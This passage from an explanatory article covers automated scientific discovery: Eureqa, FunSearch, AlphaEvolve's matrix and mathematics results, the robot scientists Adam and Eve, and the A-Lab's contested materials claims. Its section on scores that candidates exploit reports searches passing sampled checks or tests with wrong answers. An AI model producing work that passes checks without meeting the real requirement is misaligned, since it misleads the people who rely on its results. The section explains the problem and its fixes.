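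The solution in Schmidt and Lipson's main paper, *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), is to require each candidate to predict how the variables change relative to one another. Take a mass on a spring, with its units chosen so that the position x changes at the rate v and the velocity v changes at the rate −x. At the moment when x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, the position is rising at 0.8 and the velocity is falling at 0.6. The measured ratio of the two rates is

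dx/dv = v/(−x) = 0.8/(−0.6) = −1.33.

Each candidate f(x, v) gives its own prediction for dx/dv. If f stays constant as the mass moves, the changes in f due to x and v must cancel, so dx/dv = −(∂f/∂v)/(∂f/∂x). Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes, and ∂f/∂v is the rate when only v changes.

| Candidate | ∂f/∂x | ∂f/∂v | Predicted dx/dv |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + v² | 1.2 | 1.6 | −1.33 |
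| x + v | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sin²(x) + cos²(x) | 0 | 0 | none (0 divided by 0) |

Only x² + v², which is twice the energy of the mass, matches the measurement. Eureqa repeats the comparison at every recorded moment because a wrong formula can match by chance at one moment, as x + v does whenever x and v are equal. A formula's score is the average of −log(1 + error) over all the moments, where the error is the gap between the predicted and measured ratios. At the moment in the example, x² + v² gets 0 and x + v gets −0.29. The logarithm limits the effect on the score of moments when the velocity hardly changes and the ratio becomes very large.

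The test can't distinguish x² + v² from (x² + v²)² because both predict the same ratio, so the choice between them depends on the preference for short formulas. The test also does not check signs strictly. Schmidt and Lipson's printed formula omits the minus sign, and their supplement explains that they sometimes negated the ratio or compared absolute values. With absolute values, x² − v² also passes. This expression is not constant, but it is proportional to the Lagrangian, a quantity from which physicists derive equations of motion. Schmidt and Lipson counted Lagrangians among the laws they wanted to find.

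Motion-tracking cameras recorded cars on an air track, a pendulum and a double pendulum. On 32 processor cores, the search for laws took a few minutes for the simplest system and about 30 hours for the double pendulum. Starting the double pendulum search with terms from the simpler systems' laws cut the time to seven or eight hours.

The laws Eureqa found depended heavily on the data and functions people gave it. Given only positions, it found that the pendulum moves in a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations Newton's second law. When the double pendulum's data came only from fast, chaotic motion, Eureqa found the conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when the pendulum moves too fast for gravity to matter much. When the researchers removed sine and cosine, Eureqa approximated the single pendulum's exact law, ω² − 19.6 cos θ, as ω² + 9.71θ² −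 0.70θ⁴, where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. Its coefficients are close to the 9.8 and −0.82 in the standard polynomial approximation of the cosine term.

### Did the score contain the physics?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their algorithm found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer disputed this in their *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012). An earlier version of the comment had circulated since 2009, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal. *Science*, which had published Schmidt and Lipson's paper, rejected the comment.

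Part of their objection concerns an error in the supplement. For systems with more than two variables, Schmidt and Lipson allowed for the fact that when v changes, x changes too, and they filled in that change from the measurements. The predicted ratio becomes

(∂f/∂v + ∂f/∂x · dx/dv) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂v · dv/dx).

Applied to x + v in the spring example, this gives (1 − 1.33)/(1 − 0.75) = −1.33, which is the measured value, so x + v passes when it should fail. The same happens with every formula, because the top of the fraction always equals dx/dv times the bottom. Hillar and Sommer checked this on the published motion data and found that the score was indeed flat. A flat score can't guide a search, so they concluded that the program must have used a different scoring formula, probably the simpler one in the table above.

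Their main objection is that the simpler formula already contains the physics. They show that when a variable is paired with its own velocity, the test follows from Hamilton's equations, which describe how mechanical systems move. With the opposite sign, the test amounts to Newton's second law for certain forces.

This objection is only partly convincing. For a single position and velocity, the test relies on the calculus of quantities that stay constant, not on mechanics, and would work just as well on numbers of foxes and rabbits. With several moving parts, the objection is stronger. Conservation in general requires only that the changes due to all the variables add up to zero. For the energy of two cars joined by springs, the changes due to each car's position and velocity also cancel separately, which follows from Newton's second law. Eureqa was not told the laws it found, but its score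 tested each position against its own velocity and so favoured energy over other conserved quantities. Hillar and Sommer suggest using Hamilton's equations openly, since that would single out the energy itself and not every function of it.

### FunSearch: a language model makes the changes

Random changes work well enough on short formulas, but a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), has a language model write the new versions. The model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes usually make sense. A separate program runs and scores each version, so the model's mistakes can be filtered out.

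One of the problems FunSearch worked on comes from the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians call such collections cap sets, and ask how large they can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496. FunSearch found one with 512.

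FunSearch evolved only the function that decides the order in which to try the cards, rather than searching through collections of cards directly. The function was typically no more than 20 lines of code. People wrote a fixed program that adds the cards one at a time in that order and skips any that would complete a set. There are 2 to the power of 6,561 possible collections, but a good one with a regular pattern can have a very short description of this kind. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls FunSearch's result one of the first that language models produced on open problems.

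### One AlphaEvolve cycle

AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. FunSearch needed millions of attempts by a small language model and gained nothing from a larger one, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts and improves with better models.

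Its best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In a scheme like Strassen's, each multiplication combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum from the second. Finding a scheme with fewer multiplications means finding suitable weights, and checking a proposed scheme takes only routine algebra.

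The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a scoring program and a standard search program that starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually. They marked which parts of the search program AlphaEvolve could change. It was evolving a method for finding weights, not the weights themselves. A cycle then goes like this:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with other successful programs for inspiration.
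2. It assembles a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any advice from the user.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each of which gives the exact lines to replace and the new lines. Applying them to the parent produces a child program.
4. The scoring program runs the child from several random starting points. It records the smallest number of multiplications that the child reached for each matrix size, and how often it reached that number.
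5. The child goes into the database with its scores, where it can become a parent.

The second measurement in step 4 matters because the number of multiplications can stay at 49 for a long time. A program that reaches 49 in half of its runs is probably closer to 48 than one that reaches it in a tenth, and evolution can make progress only if the score reflects that difference. The system runs easy tests on new programs first to avoid wasting computing time on bad ones. The database keeps several separate populations and deliberately preserves different kinds of program, since the best one so far may not lead to further improvements.

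AlphaEvolve used a fast model for most suggestions and a slower, more capable one for occasional better ideas. It took 15 mutations to turn the standard search program into the one that produced the new matrix results. Some added random noise that faded as the search went on, and others pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The evolved program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, so the saving applies at every level when a large matrix is repeatedly divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be divided this way six times, so the new scheme takes 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12 per cent fewer.

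Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The wording needs care, as the forum post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out, because a 1968 method by Shmuel Winograd also uses 48. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The last two products can be calculated once and reused for many entries, which brings the total down to 48. But the identity holds only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. So Winograd's method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied recursively to matrix blocks. Novikov and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote.

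AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Within weeks, Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave a version that needs only ordinary fractions. In March 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* reduced the rounding errors, still with 48 multiplications. Another AI system had already reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, online in August 2026, poses finding a scheme with 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem. It warns that more computing power alone might solve the problem without yielding any mathematical insight.

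AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the existing record of 23. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as a bound that moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In Google's own systems, where small gains add up, AlphaEvolve made one central computation in the training of Gemini 23 per cent faster, which Google Cloud says cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

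### Sixty-seven problems with Terence Tao

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, reports a broader test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. The paper also reports the failures, including problems tried only briefly, so it is better evidence of what the system can do than a selection of successes.

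Most of the problems ask for an object with the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. An example proves that a value is achievable but not that it is the best possible, so AlphaEvolve can usually improve a bound from only one side. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. For one fairly easy problem, beating the published bound cost a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model.

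For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, as it had for matrices, and each program had a fixed time to improve on the best object found so far. This gives good results, but the programs are hard to interpret. In a second mode, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for one program that would work for every size of a problem, and found that showing it only small cases often led to more general ideas.

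The second mode produced the study's most complete result. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to find the smallest one. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points, whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points. The improvement is small, because the previous bound had the same first two terms and was only less precise about the rest. Another Google system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

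A hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on a related problem, which was to remove as many points as possible from a plane of q² points while keeping a certain property. At first, the number it removed grew roughly as q log q. When the researchers told it that removing about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that figure. In three dimensions, its first attempt was too complicated to analyse, but Tao and his colleagues simplified it by hand and arrived at a better construction than any known before.

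Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. They think it is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent enough time looking for, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. AI proofs of open conjectures have since come mostly from other kinds of system.

### Scores that candidates exploit

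An evolutionary search improves the score even when the score doesn't measure what its author wanted. Eureqa's trivial constants are an early example, which its developers fixed by comparing ratios of derivatives. Georgiev and colleagues ran into the same problem often enough to call it the "cheating phenomenon".

One loophole came from checking a condition only at certain points. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the scoring program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the check but breaks the rule. A search that tries thousands of functions is likely to find something like this if breaking the rule improves the score. Scores that relied on answers from cheap language models could also be exploited, because those answers were unreliable.

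The matrix problem had a similar loophole. A set of weights can come very close to multiplying matrices correctly, and a scoring program that tolerated small errors would accept it. Novikov's team had the program round every weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result, so that only exact schemes counted.

A score can also be accurate but guide the search poorly. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, the natural score is the number that touch. But cylinders that nearly touch then score no better than cylinders that are far apart, so the score doesn't reflect progress towards a solution. Georgiev's team did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

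Software has the same problem. InfoQ (2026) warns that AlphaEvolve can produce fast code that is wrong in ways the tests don't catch, and says that teams must write a score covering every property they care about. For example, a sorting program that works only on the lists in the test might run faster than every correct program. The work needed to write a good score depends on the field. A few hours were enough for the mathematicians, whose problems already had exact definitions. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

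### Where these systems stand in late 2026

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial tool. Beyer (2026) announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could use it by supplying a starting algorithm and their goals. In May, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) described applying it to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. Matej Balog, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, has also used it to improve the best theoretical estimate of how the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size, in a 2026 paper that *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) cites.

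The method no longer depends on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. The test problems already had good ways to score an answer, so the comparison doesn't show how the systems would do on a problem that nobody has yet found a way to score.

Google's newer work addresses leaky scores. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. Labomaru (2026), a Japanese AI news site, quotes the announcement as saying that the agents, which ran on Gemini 4, cut the computation needed for a fusion-energy calculation by a factor of 11.8. They also reduced its memory from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected qubits, the basic units of quantum memory. The researchers used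 Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof covers every possible input, so a candidate can't pass by working only on the test cases. People still have to state correctly what the proof must establish and decide whether a more efficient algorithm is worth having.

### The six questions

People chose the problems for all three systems. They also decided how to represent solutions, by giving Eureqa variables and operations and giving FunSearch and AlphaEvolve a starting program. Eureqa generated candidates by random mutation and crossover, while the other two used language models. Computers tested the candidates with scoring functions that people wrote and often had to repair. Physicists and mathematicians judged whether most results were valid, although exact algebra verified the matrix schemes and a proof checker verified one Kakeya construction. People also decided which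 results mattered, and for Google's own systems they could partly measure this by the computing time saved.

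## Adam, Eve and the A-Lab: machines that run experiments

Scoring AlphaEvolve's candidates takes little time or money, but testing a hypothesis about a living cell or a new ceramic requires a laboratory experiment, which may take days and use up expensive chemicals. A machine that works on such questions has to choose its experiments carefully and handle liquids, powders and instruments. In 2009 Ross King and his colleagues, then at Aberystwyth University, reported that their robot Adam had done both and found something new about yeast.

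A *self-driving laboratory* is an automated laboratory that works in a closed loop. Coley and colleagues compare ordinary automation to a toy slot car, which sets its own speed on a fixed track, and a self-driving laboratory to a self-driving car in a city. Much laboratory equipment is like the slot car.

### Yeast metabolism as a logic program

Brewer's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in 2005 biologists did not know what around 30 per cent of them did. Many genes encode enzymes, proteins that each speed up a particular chemical reaction. Yeast builds the substances it needs through chains of these reactions. If a gene is missing, a chain may break, and the yeast then stops growing unless it is given a substance from later in the chain. Biologists can therefore work out roughly where an enzyme belongs by taking a strain that lacks its gene and testing which added nutrients restore growth.

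King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, describe how their first robot did this for the reactions that make the amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine. They wrote the known reactions in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program treats each substance as a point in a network and each reaction as an arrow. It predicts that a strain will grow only if a path of arrows leads from the nutrients to all three amino acids.

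The program uses the network in two directions. By deduction, it predicts that a cell that cannot make tryptophan will not grow. By abduction, it starts from a cell that did not grow and proposes that the cell cannot make tryptophan. This is only a hypothesis, because something else might have stopped the growth. Each hypothesis links one gene to one enzyme. For the gene YPR060C, the correct hypothesis is that it encodes the enzyme that turns a substance called chorismate into prephenate, and an incorrect one is that it encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into anthranilate. Anthranilate leads to tryptophan and prephenate to the other two amino acids, so adding tryptophan alone should restore growth under the second hypothesis but not the first.

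### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose the robot has eight equally likely hypotheses about a missing gene. In experiment X, four of them predict growth and four predict none. Whatever happens, four hypotheses remain, and the probability of each rises from 1/8 to 1/4. A second experiment that splits them evenly leaves two, and a third leaves one, so three experiments can identify the correct hypothesis. Testing the hypotheses one at a time could take seven.

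Experiment Y separates one hypothesis from the other seven, so it settles the question immediately one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven possibilities. In information theory, eight equally likely hypotheses amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. Experiment X removes 1 bit, and Y removes 0.54 bits on average.

Experiments also differ in price. The robot estimated the total cost of reaching the answer if it began with experiment t:

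expected cost ≈ C + A × [p × J(growth) + (1 − p) × J(no growth)].

C is the price of experiment t and A is the average price of the other experiments available. The probability of growth, p, is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. J estimates how many more experiments the robot will need after each result. It is

J = −Σ p(h) × ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋,

where the sum covers the hypotheses that remain and the brackets mean rounding down. For equally likely hypotheses, J is 2 if four remain, 3 if seven remain and 0 if only one does.

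If X costs £10, Y costs £5 and the other experiments average £20, the estimates are:

- X: 10 + 20 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 2) = £50
- Y: 5 + 20 × (⅛ × 0 + ⅞ × 3) = £57.50

The robot would choose X even though Y is half the price, but would switch to Y if X cost more than £17.50. The formula calculates only one experiment ahead and approximates the rest, because computing the best complete sequence becomes impractical as the number of hypotheses and experiments grows.

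### How good the choices were

The group tested the method in 2004 on eight genes whose functions biologists already knew. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists nine nutrients, with relative prices from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate. Using them singly or in pairs gives 45 possible experiments per gene, or 360 in all. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the robot had five rounds, or about ten days.

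According to Hayadan, a science news site, the robot's answers were 79.5 per cent accurate when it used its own strategy for choosing experiments, 73.9 per cent when it always ran the cheapest remaining one and 57.4 per cent when it chose at random. The abstract of *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the robot's strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

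The comparison with random choice makes the method look better than it is. Phosphoenolpyruvate is in nine of the 45 possible experiments for each gene and, if an experiment costs the sum of its chemicals' prices, accounts for almost 90% of the average cost of a random choice. Much of the hundredfold saving therefore probably came from avoiding one chemical. Choosing the cheapest experiment first also avoids it, so the threefold saving over that strategy is better evidence that the robot chose well.

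The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. According to a result quoted in University of Wisconsin lecture slides, the robot and the best of the nine did not differ significantly in how many rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy.

All of this concerned known biology, and the correct answers were among the hypotheses the program could form. Even then, no experiment with the nine nutrients could tell apart three possible enzymes for the gene YDR007W. Technicians still moved the trays of yeast in and out of incubators, and about a quarter of the growth readings were unreliable, mostly because of contamination.

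Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automating the Practice of Science* that, more generally, methods for choosing experiments in this way can do badly if their assumptions are wrong, and that random sampling did better in some simulations. For example, an experiment that distinguishes between eight hypotheses may be of little use if none of them is true.

### Adam's twenty hypotheses

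Adam, the group's second machine, was fully automated. It had a freezer, three liquid-handling robots, three robotic arms and three incubators, and could start about 1,000 combinations of strain and nutrients a day. Its logical model covered about 1,200 genes, because a robot that lacks biologists' knowledge can easily rediscover it.

Adam looked for the genes behind *orphan enzymes*, enzymes that biologists believe yeast has but whose genes nobody has identified. According to the group's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam found an orphan enzyme whose reaction, if lost, should affect growth, then looked up genes that encode the same kind of enzyme in other organisms. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and proposed that those genes encode the orphan enzyme. For 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, Adam started from a known rat gene and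 found three similar genes in yeast.

Adam then grew a strain that lacked one of the candidate genes beside normal yeast, with and without a nutrient involved in nearby reactions. Each tray held 24 copies of each of the four combinations of strain and nutrient condition. For these new hypotheses, Adam used a simpler rule than the cost formula and tested whichever suitable nutrients it had. When it repeated the 2004 task, it used the full cycle of choosing experiments and got slightly better results than the first robot.

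Adam measured growth by how much light passed through each culture. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss stops growth completely, so Adam had to detect small differences in growth. It made about 6.6 million measurements and used machine learning to decide whether two sets of growth curves really differed.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King writes that seven were already known, one appeared to be wrong and 12 were new. The known ones had seemed new because Adam's database was incomplete, but they served as a useful check on its methods. The evidence for two of the 20 hypotheses fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the literature showed that one of the two was correct.

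King's team used more direct methods to check the three hypotheses about 2-aminoadipate transaminase. They purified the protein each gene encodes and found that all three could carry out the reaction. They also bred strains that lacked two of the genes, and the results agreed with Adam's. However, a public database already linked one of the three genes, YGL202W, to this enzyme. The direct tests therefore confirmed two new hypotheses, and the other ten depend on Adam's growth measurements.

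Adam proposed, apparently wrongly, that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 nutrients it tried affected yeast without BCY1 differently from normal yeast, and the odds of so clear a difference by chance were below one in 10,000. But earlier work had shown that BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the changes in growth. Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so it could not represent that explanation. The statistics were strong evidence that removing the gene affected growth, but could not establish the cause.

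Two years after publication, King wrote that nobody had reported a mistake, but this is weak support because, as far as he knew, no outside group had tried to reproduce the results. Musslick and colleagues, who include King and Fernand Gobet, who co-wrote the 2017 survey, still describe Adam as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge.

People did a lot of preparation for Adam's experiments. The University of Cambridge says its biologists helped build the yeast model, designed the basic form of the experiments and worked out why scientists had missed the genes. Technicians also often had to repair Adam.

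In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace objected that Charles Babbage's computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Adam's makers expected the same objection. In *Automating Science*, King, Schuler Costa and colleagues reply that Adam learned from observations of the physical world, so its conclusions were not simply consequences of its program, and nobody could have worked out the growth curves from its model in advance. This is a good reply about Adam's results, but they also accept that the objection has "real teeth" because neither Adam nor its successor looked for its own scientific problems.

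### Eve and drug screening

Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs against neglected tropical diseases. Standard screening tests every compound in a library. Eve instead tested some compounds, retested those that seemed to work, and learned a statistical model that related a compound's structure to its effect. It used the model to choose which compounds to test next, balancing those similar to its best ones against unfamiliar kinds that might be better.

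King and colleagues calculated that this would be cheaper than standard screening. Eve also found that TNP-470, a compound previously studied against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. Musslick and colleagues consider Eve's most significant finding to be that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, may help against malaria. These compounds are promising starting points for drug development, but they are not malaria treatments.

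Adam's hypotheses were meant to explain something about yeast, whereas Eve mostly looked for compounds that scored well, which is why King sees Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

### The A-Lab: 17 days of making powders

The A-Lab, at Berkeley, makes inorganic materials such as oxides and phosphates, which could be useful in batteries and electronics. Computers can predict far more of these compounds than chemists have time to make. In November 2023, the laboratory's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Their paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The corrected version describes the same method but gives lower figures and replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the title.

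The A-Lab team chose target compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. In these calculations, a compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The targets were stable or very nearly stable by this definition, and the calculations predicted that they would survive in air.

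**Recipes.** Chemists usually make such a compound by mixing powders and heating them. A model trained on recipes from published papers proposed up to five combinations of ingredients for each target, based on similar known materials. Another model proposed the temperature.

In the A-Lab, robotic arms moved samples between a station that weighed and mixed powders, four furnaces, and a station that ground the product and measured it with X-rays. The lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

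The A-Lab used X-rays to identify what it had made. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so the measurement is a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models identified the likely compounds from this pattern. A program then adjusted the compounds' calculated structures to fit the measurements as closely as possible, a procedure known as Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab counted a recipe as successful if the target compound made up more than half of the product.

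If the recipes from the literature failed, the A-Lab used its own results to choose new ingredients. It assumed that powders react two at a time, and tried to avoid intermediate products that left little energy to drive the final step. For example, one route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ passed through two compounds that would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom when they formed the target. The A-Lab found another route whose last step released 77, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

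In the corrected figures, 30 of the 36 successes came from the recipes based on papers and six needed this second stage. Only 30 per cent of the recipes produced their target. Most failures involved reactions that were too slow. The team made two more compounds by regrinding and reheating the samples by hand, because the robots could not do this.

### Had it made anything new?

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected that some of the fitted patterns looked nothing like the measurements. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, replied with evidence that the samples contained the right elements, but VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes him as conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality" refinement.

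Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others then examined all 43 materials, meaning the 41 and the two the team had finished by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none was new when the A-Lab paper appeared. They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes:

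| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems. The most common problem involves *disorder*. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom are spread at random over the same set of positions. The Materials Project can only represent ordered crystals, in which each kind of atom has its own positions, so it may list an ordered version of a familiar disordered material as an unknown compound. A laboratory that mixes the ingredients and gets the disordered version has made a material that chemists already know.

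Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the critics' evidence. The ordered structure should produce an extra X-ray diffraction peak near 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's sample had none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion, and the repeating distance in the crystal shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample's distance was 4.203, about a quarter of the way between the two. A quarter of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are nickel, so an ordinary disordered mixture explains the measurement.

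For other compounds, X-rays could hardly show whether the material was new. Tin and antimony atoms differ by only one electron, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and an ordered crystal of the two gives nearly the same pattern as a disordered one. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known material is then the better explanation. They identify the tin-antimony compound and four others as relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

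Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound with the improved route, had none of the four problems. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. But they argue convincingly that the A-Lab, which checked whether its target could explain the pattern, should also have checked whether known materials could explain it equally well.

*Nature* later published a correction. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. After they re-examined the patterns by hand, they judged four of the 40 inconclusive and kept 36, a success rate of 63 per cent. Reviewers checked this new analysis. (These are not the same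 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined, since that set included the two finished by hand.)

The explanation of "new" is hard to accept, because the paper's title included the phrase "novel materials" and the team had selected targets that were missing from the main database of known crystal structures. The corrected count is easier to defend. The paper now counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so a synthesis can succeed even if chemists already knew the material. The A-Lab showed that software could turn a predicted formula into a workable recipe without a published recipe for that compound, but not that a machine could recognise a new material. A short summary on the article's page still says that the laboratory "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

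### Language models in the laboratory

Adam needed a model of yeast that specialists had written in logic, and the A-Lab needed software for each of its stations. Language models reduce this preparation because they can read equipment manuals and write the commands. King warns that they need to be more reliable in a laboratory than in a conversation, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce material or hurt someone.

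Google's researchers have tried to deal with this by checking commands before a robot carries them out. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes their system, in which agents design molecules, plan experiments for a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revise the plan. Software called VERID keeps a *digital twin*, a continually updated computer model of the workbench, which records the position of the robot's arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, VERID checks for collisions, empty wells and containers that don't fit.

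In a search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, the agents found what seemed a better candidate, but control experiments showed that it did not recognise the protein. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better. The A-Lab lacked an equivalent check against other explanations. Google calls the agent system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules' sequences, check the experimental plans and supervise the robot.

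Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that researchers at the Swedish university have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve and put it to work on yeast. Eve can now identify biological questions, recommend experiments to answer them, evaluate the results and refine its own knowledge. On King's 0-to-5 scale of autonomy, a level 3 system works on a question people have set, and a level 4 system forms its own smaller questions within a broad field. Adam and the A-Lab were at level 3, and the new Eve appears to be moving towards level 4, although people still chose yeast as its subject.

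Other groups are trying to automate laboratory setup. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) describes a "self-building laboratory" from the University of Toronto, in which AI built its own digital twin and completed a real chemistry experiment. The hope is that a scientist will only have to say what to study, and AI will work out which equipment is available, what is missing and how the robots should move. Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026) reports that researchers at Nottingham have combined robots and AI in a self-driving laboratory for advanced materials.

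The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks also has an autonomous laboratory, where robots replace the usual benches. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), its co-founder Reshma Shetty says the "really wild moment" was first seeing a laboratory notebook entry that the AI model had written.

These laboratories still depend on people for physical work, as Adam depended on its technicians. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that work day and night on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and the students who deal with their breakdowns. King thinks autonomous laboratories must be able to diagnose and recover from such failures, and to distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. He also wants other laboratories to reproduce their results on different equipment. Nobody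 had done that for Adam when he wrote about it in *Scientific American*. The A-Lab's errors were found only because the team had published its X-ray patterns.

### The six questions

People chose to have Adam study orphan enzymes, Eve tropical diseases and the A-Lab a list of predicted compounds. They also represented each problem in a form the machine could use: a logical model of yeast for Adam, libraries of compounds for Eve and databases of crystal structures for the A-Lab. Adam generated its own hypotheses, Eve chose compounds to test, and the A-Lab generated recipes for compounds that other computers had predicted. Robots ran the experiments. All three machines interpreted their results, but people judged whether the results were valid and which ones mattered. Outside chemists overturned the A-Lab's main claim.

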